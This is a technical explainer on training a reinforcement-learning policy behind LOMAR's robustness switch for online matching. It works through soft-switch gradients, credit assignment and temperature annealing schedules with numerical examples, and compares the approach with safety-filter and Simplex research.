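A policy can still learn behind a hard switch. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies a filter that intervenes only when an action would make it impossible to guarantee safety from then on. The paper proves that a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges behind this filter. When the resulting policy runs with the same filter, its long-run reward matches that of the best policy that is always safe. In tests with a simulated car, policies trained behind approximate versions of the filter matched or exceeded the final reward of policies trained without it. On one of the two tasks, a filter also made learning substantially faster. *FAITH* (2026), whose experiments include humanoid robots, likewise trains its policy through a filter and adds no safety term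 to the reward.

A hard switch therefore need not lower the best achievable result, if training can reach that result. The filter in the theorem lets every safe action through, so even a random policy may have many of its proposed actions executed. LOMAR's switch is much stricter when ρ is high.

The theorem also assumes that the filter's decision depends only on the current state and the proposed action, and that the policy observes the same state. LOMAR's switch also uses the expert's virtual record, which Li and colleagues don't list among their network's inputs. Two arrivals can therefore give the policy identical inputs even though the switch would accept a proposal at one and reject it at the other. Li and colleagues didn't test a policy trained behind the hard switch, so how severe the gridlock is in matching remains unknown.

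### Pretraining the policy

Li and colleagues accept that training the policy alone until its proposals are reasonable, then continuing its training behind the switch, may partly solve the problem. They object that this uses resources to train another model, and that the policy may get stuck in habits that suited it when it acted alone.

The first reason matters little at the scale of the LOMAR experiments. Training LOMAR usually took less than eight hours on one graphics processor, about as long as training the policy alone, so full pretraining would roughly double a short training time.

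The second reason is more serious. Pretraining makes a policy confident, including in some proposals that the switch will reject. Suppose the policy proposes B 99% of the time, the switch rejects B, and a third item would pass and earn more than the expert's choice. The policy proposes that item in less than 1% of runs, so the signal in its favor is as weak as in the calculation above. Pretraining therefore removes the gridlock at most arrivals but leaves it at those where the policy most needs to change. Li and colleagues did not measure how much this matters. Their baseline, DRL-OS, adds the switch to a pretrained policy only at test time, so the policy never trains behind it.

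### Penalising rejected proposals

Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the switch rejects a proposal. A fixed penalty helps the policy distinguish accepted proposals from rejected ones, but it can't help if the switch rejects everything, because every proposal then leads to $Q(e)$ minus the same penalty and the expected gradient is still zero. A penalty that grows with the shortfall also helps the policy distinguish rejected proposals from each other. If two rejected proposals have switching margins of −0.5 and −2.8, the policy learns to favor the one at −0.5 because it came closer to passing.

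Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with a graded penalty, the squared size of the filter's correction. But the penalty's weight needs care, because Markgraf and colleagues found that large weights could make performance on a pendulum task much worse. In matching, a penalty also changes the goal. Once the system is deployed, a rejected proposal has the same result as proposing the expert's action, so penalizing it may make the policy too cautious near the limit, where it could have outperformed the expert.

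Phan and colleagues found that controllers learned better when rejected proposals were penalized than when they were replaced in the training records. They trained controllers to balance an inverted pendulum for a million steps. One group learned from records in which the baseline controller's action replaced each rejected proposal, while the other group's records kept the rejected proposal and gave it a large negative reward. They then tested each controller alone from 1,000 starting positions, stopping a trial at the first proposal that the switch would have rejected. Controllers from the first group failed every trial, after about 15 steps on average, while those from the second completed all 500 steps every time.

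This comparison exaggerates the problem with replacement. The test removed the fallback, which a policy trained behind a switch may come to depend on. The results also depend on which actions are recorded for training. Phan and colleagues used two training algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. TRPO learns only from the current policy's own choices. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that for such algorithms, the record must contain the action the policy proposed, even if the system carried out a different one. DDPG uses a critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends training a critic on the actions carried out, but a critic trained only on those never learns what would have happened after a rejected proposal.

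Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) obtained much better results with replacement in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Across five learning algorithms on pendulum and quadrotor tasks, replacement performed better on average than the other two kinds of safeguard they tested. Adding a penalty improved its performance further.

### Retraining while the expert acts

The 2019 Neural Simplex Architecture was an early attempt to learn from rejected proposals after deployment. In the original Simplex designs, the advanced controller stayed off after a failure until someone turned it back on. Phan and colleagues used a neural network as the advanced controller and kept it running while the baseline controller drove the machine. At each step, the network proposed an action, and a simulator predicted the state that action would have led to one step later. They added the proposal, the predicted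 state and a reward to a pool of training examples, with a large penalty if the baseline controller might not have recovered from the action. The network regained control once the machine was well clear of danger.

Phan and colleagues ran a rover from 10,000 starting points, and the baseline controller took over in 456 of the runs. It was in control for 70,974 steps, each of which produced one update to the network. They then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting points. Runs with an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because the examples collected during the takeovers came from situations that the rover actually encountered.

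This scheme shows the policy what its own proposal would have done, which a hard switch hides. However, the rover's network was already competent, so it did not face the gridlock of an untrained policy. The method also needs a critic that can learn from isolated steps. In matching, the benefit of saving an item's capacity appears only at a later arrival, so one simulated step reveals little. REINFORCE, moreover, needs the return from a complete run.

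Phan and colleagues never trained the network on the baseline controller's actions, because they expected imitation to reduce performance. Later Simplex designs also use the expert as a teacher. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), a verified "teacher" controller protects the machine and corrects unsafe learning by a pretrained "student". *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) stores the teacher's actions and the resulting rewards as training data, and uses them more when the machine is close to its safety limits. Because the student learns from the rewards rather than only copying the actions, it can still learn better actions than the teacher's. These schemes protect a real machine while it learns. LOMAR trains on recorded problems, where a bad match does no harm, so it can carry out some of the proposals that a hard switch would reject.

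## The softmax switch and its gradient

During training, Li and colleagues replace the hard switch with a random choice between the learned policy and the expert at each arrival. The switching margin determines the probability of choosing each one. A proposal that narrowly fails the switching condition still goes ahead almost half the time. One that fails badly goes ahead less often, and the temperature controls how much less.

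### The follow probability

The probability of following the policy is

$$q = \frac{e^{R_{\text{diff}}/t}}{1+e^{R_{\text{diff}}/t}},$$

where $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the switching margin and $t$ is the temperature. This is a softmax over two options, in which following the policy has a score of $R_{\text{diff}}$ and following the expert has a score of 0. The 1 in the denominator is the expert's term, $e^0$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{R_{\text{diff}}/t}$ gives $1/(1+e^{-R_{\text{diff}}/t})$, which is the logistic function, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use to turn any number into a probability.

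The odds of following the policy, $q/(1-q)$, equal $e^{R_{\text{diff}}/t}$. The odds are 1 when the margin $R_{\text{diff}}$ is zero, and each increase of $t$ in the margin multiplies them by about 2.7. The table gives the probability of following the policy for margins from the two-item example, in which the first arrival is worth 3 at item A and 2 at item B, and the expert takes A.

| Margin | $t=10$ | $t=1$ | $t=0.1$ | Hard switch |
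|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.8 (proposing B at ρ = 0.6) | 0.43 | 0.057 | under 0.001 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.4 (proposing B at ρ = 0.2) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1.2 (proposing A at ρ = 0.6) | 0.53 | 0.77 | over 0.999 | 1 |

At a temperature of 10 with the softmax switch, a proposal that the hard switch would always reject goes ahead 43% of the time, but the expert also overrides about half of the proposals that the hard switch would accept.

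The margin is measured in units of reward, so the temperature is too, and whether a given temperature is high depends on the size of the rewards. A match is worth at most 5 in the film-rating problems that Li and colleagues used, and at most 1 in their second set of problems, which assigns crowdsourced tasks to workers. The same temperature would therefore tend to make the switch softer in the second set. The switch's temperature is separate from any temperature in the softmax that turns the policy's scores into probabilities.

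When LOMAR sets an unknown weight limit to infinity, the margin becomes infinite for any proposal to use more of an item than the expert has used. The follow probability is then exactly zero at any temperature, so the soft switch blocks the proposal just as the hard switch does. Training therefore needs a finite limit, such as the largest weight in the training data, even if the deployed switch uses infinity.

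Free disposal changes the margin but not the formula for $q$. Proposing B at ρ = 0.6 then has a margin of −1, so the follow probability is 0.48 at a temperature of 10 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1.

### The mixed distribution

Let $p_{\text{policy}}(x)$ be the probability that the learned policy's softmax gives to action $x$, which may be a skip, and let $p_{\text{expert}}(x)$ be the expert's probability of choosing it. A deterministic expert such as the greedy algorithm puts probability 1 on a single action, and if the item it chose is already full, a skip takes that action's place. The system carries out action $x$ with probability

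$$p(x) = q\,p_{\text{policy}}(x) + (1-q)\,p_{\text{expert}}(x).$$

The corresponding equation in the LOMAR paper, equation (4), swaps the two weights. It multiplies the policy's distribution by $1-p_{os}$ and the expert's by $p_{os}$, although the same page defines $p_{os}$ as the probability of following the policy. With those weights, a low temperature would produce the reverse of the hard switch. At a margin of −2.8 and a temperature of 1, the system would follow the policy 94% of the time.

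Two other statements in the paper fit only the corrected version. Li and colleagues recommend a high temperature at the start so that the policy can explore instead of "sticking to the expert's decisions". Raising the temperature gives the policy more control over rejected proposals if $q$ multiplies the policy's distribution, but less under the printed weights. They also state that training with ρ = 0 is equivalent to training the policy alone. At ρ = 0 the margin is never negative, so once the policy has earned some reward, the corrected formula almost always follows it at a low temperature, while the printed one would almost always follow the expert.

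Li and colleagues' two-page summary from May 2023 omits the equation and says only that the switch is approximated "probabilistically" during training. An implementation based on the printed equation needs the weights swapped.

### LOMAR's training algorithm

Training repeats the following steps for every arrival in a problem.

1. Run the expert virtually and update its record, as in deployment.
2. Compute the policy's scores, turn them into probabilities, and find the switching margin of the top-scoring option.
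3. Compute the follow probability $q$ and the mixed distribution $p$.
4. Draw an action from $p$, carry it out, collect its reward and update the item's remaining capacity.

After the last arrival, the program stores the run's actions and total reward. Once it has $n$ runs, it updates θ with the gradient estimate

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\tau_i)\sum_v \nabla_\theta \log p(x_{v,i}).$$

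This is REINFORCE with the mixed distribution in place of the policy's own, both for sampling actions and inside the logarithm. The two must match because the policy gradient formula holds only for the distribution that produced the actions. The LOMAR paper's formula has no baseline, and it leaves out the factor $1/n$, which only changes the step size.

For the film-rating problems, Li and colleagues trained on 20,000 instances, each with 10 films and 60 users. They went through the set 300 times in batches of 100, which comes to 60,000 updates at one update per batch. They built their code on that of Alomrani and colleagues.

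Drawing actions from the mixture also reduces the mismatch between training and deployment. Suppose the policy chooses B for the first arrival 70% of the time and A otherwise. If it trains alone, it meets a second arrival with only B left in 30% of runs. With the soft switch at ρ = 0.6, this happens in 70% of runs at a temperature of 10 and in 96% at a temperature of 1. The policy gets much more practice in the situation that follows an override and can learn that taking a reward of 1 at B is better than skipping.

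### The policy's share of the credit

When the system carries out A, the choice may have come from the policy or from the expert. The gradient of the mixed distribution divides the credit between them. For now, treat $q$ as a fixed number. The expert's probabilities don't depend on θ, so

$$\nabla_\theta p(x) = q\,\nabla_\theta p_{\text{policy}}(x).$$

Writing both gradients in terms of logarithms, as in the derivation of REINFORCE, and dividing by $p(x)$ gives

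$$\nabla_\theta \log p(x) = r(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{policy}}(x), \qquad r(x) = \frac{q\,p_{\text{policy}}(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The factor $r(x)$ is the policy's share of the credit for $x$, meaning the probability that the policy made the choice, given that the system carried out $x$. If the expert would never have chosen $x$, the share is 1, however small $q$ is. If $x$ is also the expert's action, the share is less than 1 whenever $q < 1$, and it shrinks towards zero as the system relies more on the expert.

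In the two-item example, B has a margin of −2.8 at ρ = 0.6. Suppose again that the policy chooses B with probability 0.7 and A with probability 0.3. At a temperature of 10, $q$ is 0.43. The system carries out A with probability 0.43 × 0.3 + 0.57 = 0.70, and the policy accounts for 0.13 of that, so $r(A)$ is 0.13/0.70, or about 0.18. At a temperature of 1, $r(A)$ is 0.018.

The next table shows the calculation of the gradient with respect to B's score. The derivative of $\log p_{\text{policy}}$ is 0.3 for B and −0.7 for A. In the future where the second arrival is worth 5 at A and 1 at B, and goes to the item still free, choosing A first returns 4 and choosing B first returns 7.

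| | Policy alone | $t=10$ | $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow probability $q$ | 1 | 0.43 | 0.057 |
| Chance that the system carries out B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.040 |
| Credit share $r(B)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit share $r(A)$ | 1 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| Gradient estimate after B | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Gradient estimate after A | −2.80 | −0.52 | −0.05 |
| Average gradient | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.036 |

Behind a hard switch, the average would be zero. With the soft switch it is $q$ times what the policy would get alone. This holds for any set of actions. If $Q(x)$ is the expected total reward after the system carries out $x$, the average contribution of one arrival is

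$$\sum_x p(x)\,Q(x)\,r(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{policy}}(x) = q\sum_x Q(x)\,\nabla_\theta p_{\text{policy}}(x).$$

Without the credit share, the program would treat every action as the policy's own choice, and the estimate after A would be −2.80 at every temperature. At a temperature of 10, the average gradient would be −1.32 instead of 0.27, and the policy would wrongly learn to choose A. The expert produces A so often, always with a positive return, that the policy would copy the expert.

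Another way to assign credit is to record the coin flips and count only the actions that the policy chose. This gives the same average but more noise, because the future depends on the action and not on whether the policy or the expert chose it. At a temperature of 10, the standard deviation of a single estimate is 1.51 with recorded coin flips and 1.20 with the credit share.

A low follow probability still makes learning slow. At a temperature of 1, the system carries out B in about one run in 25, so it has only a 34% chance of carrying out B at least once in ten runs. At a temperature of 10, that chance is 97%. The program needs about seven times as many runs at a temperature of 1 as at 10 to estimate the average gradient with the same percentage error.

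A high temperature lets the policy try more of its own plans, but it also lets the expert interrupt more of them. The table leaves out these interruptions, which happen because the soft switch also operates at the second arrival. After the system has given the first arrival to B, the expert's virtual choice for the second is also B, which is full. If the coin flip selects the expert, the system therefore skips an arrival that is worth 5 at A. Proposing A has a margin of 7 − 0.6 × 4 = 4.6, so the follow probability is 0.99 at a temperature of 1 but only 0.61 at a temperature of 10. Even if the policy always proposes A at this point, choosing B first returns an average of 5.07 at a temperature of 10, compared with 6.95 at a temperature of 1. Including the second switch lowers the average gradient at the first arrival from 0.27 to 0.10 at the higher temperature and leaves it at about 0.036 at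 the lower one.

### What the follow probability leaves out of the gradient

The derivation treated $q$ as fixed. Without that assumption, the gradient has a second term:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(x) = \frac{q\,\nabla_\theta p_{\text{policy}}(x) + \big[p_{\text{policy}}(x)-p_{\text{expert}}(x)\big]\nabla_\theta q}{p(x)}.$$

The follow probability is a smooth function of the margin, with slope $q(1-q)/t$. Li and colleagues emphasize this smoothness, which they say lets backpropagation train θ. But the second term is useful only if the margin also changes smoothly with θ.

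The margin depends on the rewards and matches so far, the expert's virtual record and the current proposal. At a given arrival, everything except the proposal is already fixed. The fixed quantities depend on θ only through earlier random choices, which have their own terms in the REINFORCE sum. LOMAR defines the proposal as the top-scoring option and doesn't redefine it for training. A small change in θ usually leaves the same option on top, so the margin doesn't change. When a different option takes the lead, the margin jumps. The margin's derivative with respect to θ is therefore zero except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist.

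On this reading, the useful gradient comes entirely through $p_{\text{policy}}$, and the slope of the soft switch contributes nothing. The soft switch helps because it keeps $q$ above zero, so some rejected proposals still go ahead and the program can observe what they return. In the example at a temperature of 10, a switch whose probability of following the policy jumped from 0.43 below the threshold to 0.53 above it would give almost the same gradients.

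However, the jumps affect the result of training. Suppose that, at ρ = 0.6 and a temperature of 1, the policy gives A a very slightly higher probability than B. A is then the top proposal, and its margin of 1.2 gives a follow probability of 0.77. When the system follows the policy, it draws the action from $p_{\text{policy}}$, so it carries out B in about 38% of runs. If B becomes slightly more likely than A, the margin drops to −2.8 and the system carries out B in only 3% of runs. With returns of 4 and 7, the average return falls from 5.15 to 4.09. The gradient increases B's probability on both sides of this drop, so training moves the policy across it. Even a policy that always chose B would average only 4.17.

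The deployed system takes A on both sides, so in this example the drop does not affect its choice. But the calculation points to a weakness in the method. At any one arrival, the same $q$ multiplies every option, so the gradient has the same direction as if the policy fully controlled that choice, and it includes no penalty for proposing something that the switch will reject. The policy can still adapt to the switch through the situations it meets afterwards and the returns it gets there.

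### Computing a follow probability for each candidate

A small change to the method deals with this problem. The program first draws a proposal $a$ from $p_{\text{policy}}$ and then computes the follow probability $q(a)$ from the margin of that proposal. If the coin favors the policy, the system carries out $a$. Otherwise, it carries out the expert's action. The mixed distribution becomes

$$p(x) = q(x)\,p_{\text{policy}}(x) + p_{\text{expert}}(x)\sum_a \big(1-q(a)\big)\,p_{\text{policy}}(a).$$

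This needs a margin for every option, which means at most 11 per arrival with ten items and a skip. However, the expert runs only once, and the margins differ by little more than the proposal's own weight and one term of the reserve.

Each $q(a)$ belongs to a fixed option, so θ can't change it by putting a different option on top. The gradient now has no missing term, and it no longer depends on jumps. With a deterministic expert whose action is $e$, the average contribution of one arrival is

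$$\sum_a q(a)\,\big[Q(a)-Q(e)\big]\,\nabla_\theta p_{\text{policy}}(a).$$

This sum includes every proposal, weighted by its probability of being accepted, whereas the corresponding sum for a hard switch included only the accepted proposals. As the temperature falls toward zero, the weights approach 1 for proposals the hard switch would accept and 0 for those it would reject. Proposals with a margin of exactly zero keep a weight of one half.

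In the two-item example, this version gives the same gradients as the table as long as B is the policy's top choice. Adding a third option shows how they differ. Suppose the expert's action A leads to a total reward of 4, option B leads to 7 with a margin of −2.8, and option C leads to 6 with a margin of 2. The hard switch would reject B and take A, so the deployed system would earn only 4 if the policy proposed B, but 6 if it proposed C.

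With a single $q$ for all options, the gradient favors B over C at every temperature, since 7 is more than 6. With a separate $q$ for each option, the policy learns to favor the option with the largest $q(a)[Q(a)-Q(e)]$.

| Option | Gain over the expert | $q(a)$ at $t=10$ | Weighted gain | $q(a)$ at $t=1$ | Weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | 0.43 | 1.29 | 0.057 | 0.17 |
| C | 2 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.88 | 1.76 |

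At a temperature of 10, B still has the larger weighted gain. C overtakes B at a temperature of about 6. At a temperature of 1, C has about ten times the weighted gain of B, and the policy learns to propose C. The version with separate follow probabilities therefore teaches the policy which proposals will pass, but only once the temperature is low enough.

Using a separate follow probability for each action also helps a confident policy discover an alternative. If the policy chooses B 99% of the time and C 1% of the time, then at a temperature of 1 the single-$q$ method carries out C in about 0.06% of runs, because it applies B's low follow probability to C. With separate probabilities, C is carried out in 0.88% of runs, about 15 times as often. C is still rare, so exploration is still needed.

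The two versions behave almost identically when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one option, because the drawn proposal is then almost always the top-scoring one. Li and colleagues report no comparison between them, so it is unknown whether the final reward differs on real matching problems.

### Why the soft switch stays in training

LOMAR's guarantee applies only to the hard switch. At any positive temperature, a soft switch has a nonzero probability of following a proposal with a finite negative margin, so if deployed it would sometimes carry out proposals that break the switching condition.

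The proof of the guarantee shows that the safety margin never shrinks while the system acts on the expert's decisions. So if the system carries out a proposal with a margin of −2.8 and leaves every later decision to the expert, its final reward can fall at most 2.8 below the required level. The worst case in the two-item example reaches this limit, because the system finishes with 2 when it needs 4.8.

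At a temperature of 1, the system would carry out B 4% of the time. If each of 60 arrivals carried a 4% risk of such an action, the chance of at least one would be about 91%. Even a low probability of failure doesn't satisfy the guarantee, because it covers every problem instance.

LOMAR therefore uses the soft switch only in offline training. Even a policy trained with the printed equation's reversed weights would have the guarantee once the hard switch was in place, although its average reward might be lower.

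During training on a physical machine, a soft switch would sometimes carry out a command that the expert could not recover from, so this method would need a simulator.

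## Lowering the temperature during training

LOMAR trains with a soft switch and runs with a hard one, so the policy has to adapt to the hard switch before training ends. To do this, Li and colleagues suggest starting with a high temperature and lowering it as the policy improves, to make the policy "more aware" of the switch. Neither their paper nor the README of their published code gives a starting value, final value or cooling rate.

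### The two limits

The follow probability depends on the switching margin divided by the temperature. As the temperature rises, this quotient shrinks towards zero and the follow probability approaches one half, whatever the margin. When the temperature is much larger than the margin, the follow probability is roughly

$$q \approx \frac12 + \frac{R_{\text{diff}}}{4t},$$

which gives 0.43 for a margin of −2.8 at a temperature of 10.

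As the temperature falls towards zero, the quotient grows in magnitude without limit, so the follow probability approaches 1 for any positive margin and 0 for any negative one, as with the hard switch.

As the temperature falls, the soft switch takes longest to match the hard one when the margin is small. The two agree at least 99% of the time once the size of the margin is about 4.6 times the temperature. A margin of −2.8 reaches that point at a temperature of 0.61, but a margin of 0.4 reaches it only at 0.087.

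### What a high temperature explores

A high temperature lets the system try rejected proposals, which is useful for testing single departures from the expert. But the expert also interrupts about half of the acceptable proposals, so a high temperature is poor for testing a long series of departures. Suppose a plan succeeds only if the policy controls five specific arrivals, each with a margin of 1.2. The policy controls all five in 4% of runs at a temperature of 10, in 27% at a temperature of 1, and in almost every run at 0.1.

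Exploration here means carrying out what the policy proposes, which is separate from the randomness in the policy's own choices. The switch's temperature can't make up for a lack of that randomness. In the earlier example, where the policy chooses option B 99% of the time and option C 1% of the time, raising the temperature from 1 to 10 increases the share of runs that carry out C only from 0.06% to 0.43%. The share can never exceed 0.5%, because B's negative margin keeps the follow probability below one half. If the policy stops choosing C altogether, no switch setting can make it choose C again. Keeping C among the policy's choices requires spreading out the policy's own probabilities, for example by dividing its scores by a separate temperature or by adding a small reward for randomness. LOMAR's published training algorithm includes neither.

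The soft switch limits how far the system strays because shortfalls add up and lower the follow probability. Suppose two consecutive arrivals resemble the first one in the two-item example, and there are enough items for the policy to depart from the expert both times. If the first departure goes ahead at a margin of −2.8, the second has a margin of −5.6. The second departure's follow probability is 0.36 at a temperature of 10 and 0.004 at a temperature of 1.

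### The gap between the soft and the deployed system

At any given temperature, training optimizes the average reward of a system that uses the soft switch at that temperature. The deployed system will be different, so the best policy for the soft switch may perform badly in deployment.

The earlier three-option example shows the difference. The expert's action leads to 4, option B to 7 with a margin of −2.8, and option C to 6 with a margin of 2.

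| Switch | Average reward if the policy always proposes B | Average reward if it always proposes C |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, $t=10$ | 5.29 | 5.10 |
| Soft, $t=1$ | 4.17 | 5.76 |
| Hard | 4 | 6 |

At a temperature of 10, B scores higher than the other proposal on the training objective. But with the hard switch used in deployment, B earns no more than the expert would alone. Lowering the temperature brings the training objective closer to the deployed one, and B eventually scores lower than the other proposal.

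With a separate follow probability for each option, the gradient reflects this change. In LOMAR's published version, the gradient at this arrival still favors B, and cooling only makes it smaller. Cooling also changes the rest of the run, where the policy more often has to continue from a position the expert chose, and the expert less often interrupts a plan that the hard switch would allow. In this version, cooling therefore mainly helps the policy learn to cope with overrides and does little to help it learn to avoid them.

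The policy also samples its action from its softmax during training, but always takes the top-scoring option once deployed. Lowering the switch's temperature doesn't close this gap, which closes only as the policy's scores move apart.

The argument for waiting is that cooling too early brings back the gridlock, in which the policy gets no feedback on proposals that the switch rejects. LOMAR trains on batches of 100 problems. Suppose the policy proposes B once in each problem. At a temperature of 10, about 43 runs in the batch carry out B, and at 1, about six do. At 0.5, only about three batches in ten contain even one such run, and at 0.3, fewer than one in a hundred do.

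Li and colleagues tie the cooling to the policy's performance, but the reward during training is a poor measure of that because the expert makes half of the decisions at a high temperature and earns a decent reward even when the policy is useless. A better check is to run the current policy behind the hard switch on held-out problems and record both the reward and the share of proposals that pass.

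### Matching the temperature to the rewards

The temperature has to be proportional to the rewards, which reach 5 per match in the film-rating problems but only 1 in the crowdsourcing problems. Dividing every reward by five turns a margin of −2.8 into −0.56. At a temperature of 1, this raises the follow probability from 0.06 to 0.36, which makes a fairly strict switch lenient. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 restores the original behavior.

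The largest weight is only a rough guide, because margins also grow as rewards accumulate over a run. The greedy expert averaged a reward of 11 on the film-rating problems. If the system and the expert both have 11 near the end of a run and the reserve is zero, the margin is $(1-\rho)\times 11$. At a temperature of 1, ρ = 0.4 gives a margin of 6.6 and a follow probability of 0.999, while ρ = 0.8 gives a margin of 2.2 and a follow probability of 0.90. The same temperature therefore gives a softer switch at a high robustness level than at a low one, and often early in a run than late.

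It is safer to set the temperature from the margins, which can be recorded by running the untrained policy on a few hundred training problems with the soft switch in place. If the temperature starts at several times the typical margin size, the switch is initially close to a coin flip, and it becomes close to the hard switch as the temperature falls to a tenth of the typical margin size or less.

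### An illustrative schedule

The numbers below are an invented illustration, since Li and colleagues published no schedule. Their film-rating training comes to about 60,000 updates. Suppose the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1 over that time. Exponential cooling multiplies it by the same factor at every update, so that after $k$ updates

$$t_k = 10 \times 0.01^{\,k/60{,}000}.$$

Linear cooling subtracts the same amount each time. The table gives the temperature and the follow probability under both.

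| Update | Exponential: $t$ | $q$ at −2.8 | $q$ at +0.4 | Linear: $t$ | $q$ at −2.8 | $q$ at +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 10 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 15,000 | 3.2 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 7.5 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 5.1 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 45,000 | 0.32 | under 0.001 | 0.78 | 2.6 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 60,000 | 0.1 | under 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.1 | under 0.001 | 0.98 |

The two schedules start and end at the same temperatures but differ greatly in between. Under linear cooling, the temperature is below 1 for only the last 9% of training, so the policy gets very little practice with anything like the hard switch. Under exponential cooling, it is below 1 for half of training, but feedback on the proposal at −2.8 fades sooner. That proposal's follow probability drops below 1% after about 36,500 updates, compared with about 57,000 under linear cooling.

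For the crowdsourcing problems, a first guess would divide both end points by five, which gives a fall from 2 to 0.02.

### Gumbel-softmax annealing

The technique of lowering a temperature to turn a soft choice into a hard one predates LOMAR. It is called annealing, after the slow cooling of metal. The best-known example in machine learning is the Gumbel-softmax, which Eric Jang, Shixiang Gu and Ben Poole introduced in 2016.

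The method starts from a fact about random numbers. If a program adds noise from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each option's score and takes the highest total, it picks each option with exactly its softmax probability. Taking the highest total blocks the gradient, so the Gumbel-softmax replaces that step with

$$y = \text{softmax}\big((s+g)/\tau\big),$$

where $s$ are the scores, $g$ is the noise and $\tau$ is the temperature. The result is a blend of the options. At a low temperature, nearly all of its weight falls on one of them.

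*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this much as LOMAR uses its switch. Its controllers have a small memory with a fixed number of states. During training, they use blends of those states while the temperature falls, and the final controller uses one state at a time.

The Gumbel-softmax temperature changes how blended the result is, but not how often each option gets the largest weight. With scores of 0.4 and 0, the first option gets the largest weight 60% of the time at every temperature. LOMAR's temperature, by contrast, changes the odds of accepting a proposal. A proposal with a margin of 0.4 goes ahead 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% of the time at 0.1. Cooling LOMAR's switch therefore stops the system from trying rejected proposals, whereas cooling a Gumbel-softmax doesn't by itself stop the program from trying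 the less likely option. A cooling schedule that works for one may be too fast for the other.

Published schedules vary widely. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) lowers the temperature exponentially from 1 to 0.5, which takes about 23,000 steps at its stated decay rate. *Elastic Attention* (2026) also cools exponentially to a minimum, for a two-way gate whose formula resembles LOMAR's follow probability with added noise. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026), which trains a model to select the useful parts of an image, first holds the temperature at 1 while the rest of the model still receives the whole image, so bad selections do no harm. The temperature then falls to 0.1 along a cosine curve, which is slow at both ends and fast in the middle. LOMAR could also start with a constant temperature, though its bad proposals would still reduce reward during training.

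### The phase-aware router

*Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to carry out household tasks in a text simulation. The model has four small add-on modules, and a router chooses which one handles each step. The paper calls the modules experts, but they learn along with everything else and none is a trusted fallback. The router's temperature falls linearly from 2.0 to 0.5 over 3,000 steps and then stays there.

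Yang and colleagues say that the high initial temperature encourages the router to explore, but the temperature can affect the router's choice only indirectly, through the gradients that change the scores. Their router takes the top-scoring module in training as well as in use, and dividing all the scores by the same temperature doesn't change which is highest. In LOMAR, by contrast, the temperature directly changes what the system does.

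One part of the router's training combines a hard rule with a soft gradient. To discourage needless changes of module, the program charges a penalty each time the router picks a different module from one step to the next. It counts these changes exactly when it computes the penalty. A count has no useful gradient, so for the gradient the program substitutes the probability that two independent draws from the router's distributions would differ:

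$$1-\sum_k p_{t,k}\,p_{t+1,k}.$$

Here $p_{t,k}$ is the probability that the router gives to module $k$ at step $t$.

If there are only two modules and the first scores 1 point higher at both steps, the router picks it both times, so the exact penalty is zero. The substitute is 0.47 at a temperature of 2.0 and 0.21 at 0.5, so lowering the temperature brings it closer to the exact penalty.

This trick would not help train a policy behind LOMAR's hard switch, because a soft gradient can't provide a reward that nobody observed. Yang and colleagues likewise train the router's choice of module with REINFORCE and use the substitute only for the penalty.

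They tested cooling only together with other changes, so their results show little about its own effect. The full system completed 93.8% of tasks. With cooling but without the penalty, it completed 85.2%. The router also changed modules about 36 times per task instead of about 8, so cooling alone evidently did not make it settle.

### Fixed, scheduled and learned temperatures

The clearest evidence against fast cooling comes from *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), which trains a network to write and run small programs. All the runs lasted 100,000 steps and differed only in how long the cooling took. Accuracy on this task was 0% with 1,000 steps of cooling, 41% with 5,000, and 100% with anything from 10,000 to 100,000.

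The shape of the cooling curve can matter too. *Reservoir of Importance* (2026) uses training to select which weights to keep in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Exponential cooling consistently worked better than linear cooling, both in predicting text and in answering questions. According to the paper, this is because a fast early drop followed by small refinements balances exploration and convergence better. The result fits the sample schedule above, where linear cooling left little time near the hard switch.

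It is less clear whether a schedule is better than a well-chosen constant temperature. Cumlin and Chatterjee (2026), in *Differentiable Systematic Resampling for Variational Sequential Monte Carlo*, tested both on particle filters, which track something hidden by keeping many guesses about it. At each step, the filter copies likely guesses and drops unlikely ones, depending on which side of a threshold certain numbers fall. During training, they replaced the thresholds with the same S-shaped curve that LOMAR uses, then restored the hard thresholds for testing.

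The table gives their results for a chaotic system observed through a noisy simulated camera. The error is in decibels, so more negative is better. The last row is from a run that lowered the temperature linearly over the first 300 of 500 passes through the data.

| Temperature in training | Error in testing (dB) | Median size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −28.31 | 14,842 |
| 0.05 | −29.56 | 6,457 |
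| 0.1 | −29.94 | 4,174 |
| 0.5 | −30.21 | 2,546 |
| 1.0 | −29.91 | 2,306 |
| 1.0 falling to 0.1 | −30.33 | not reported |

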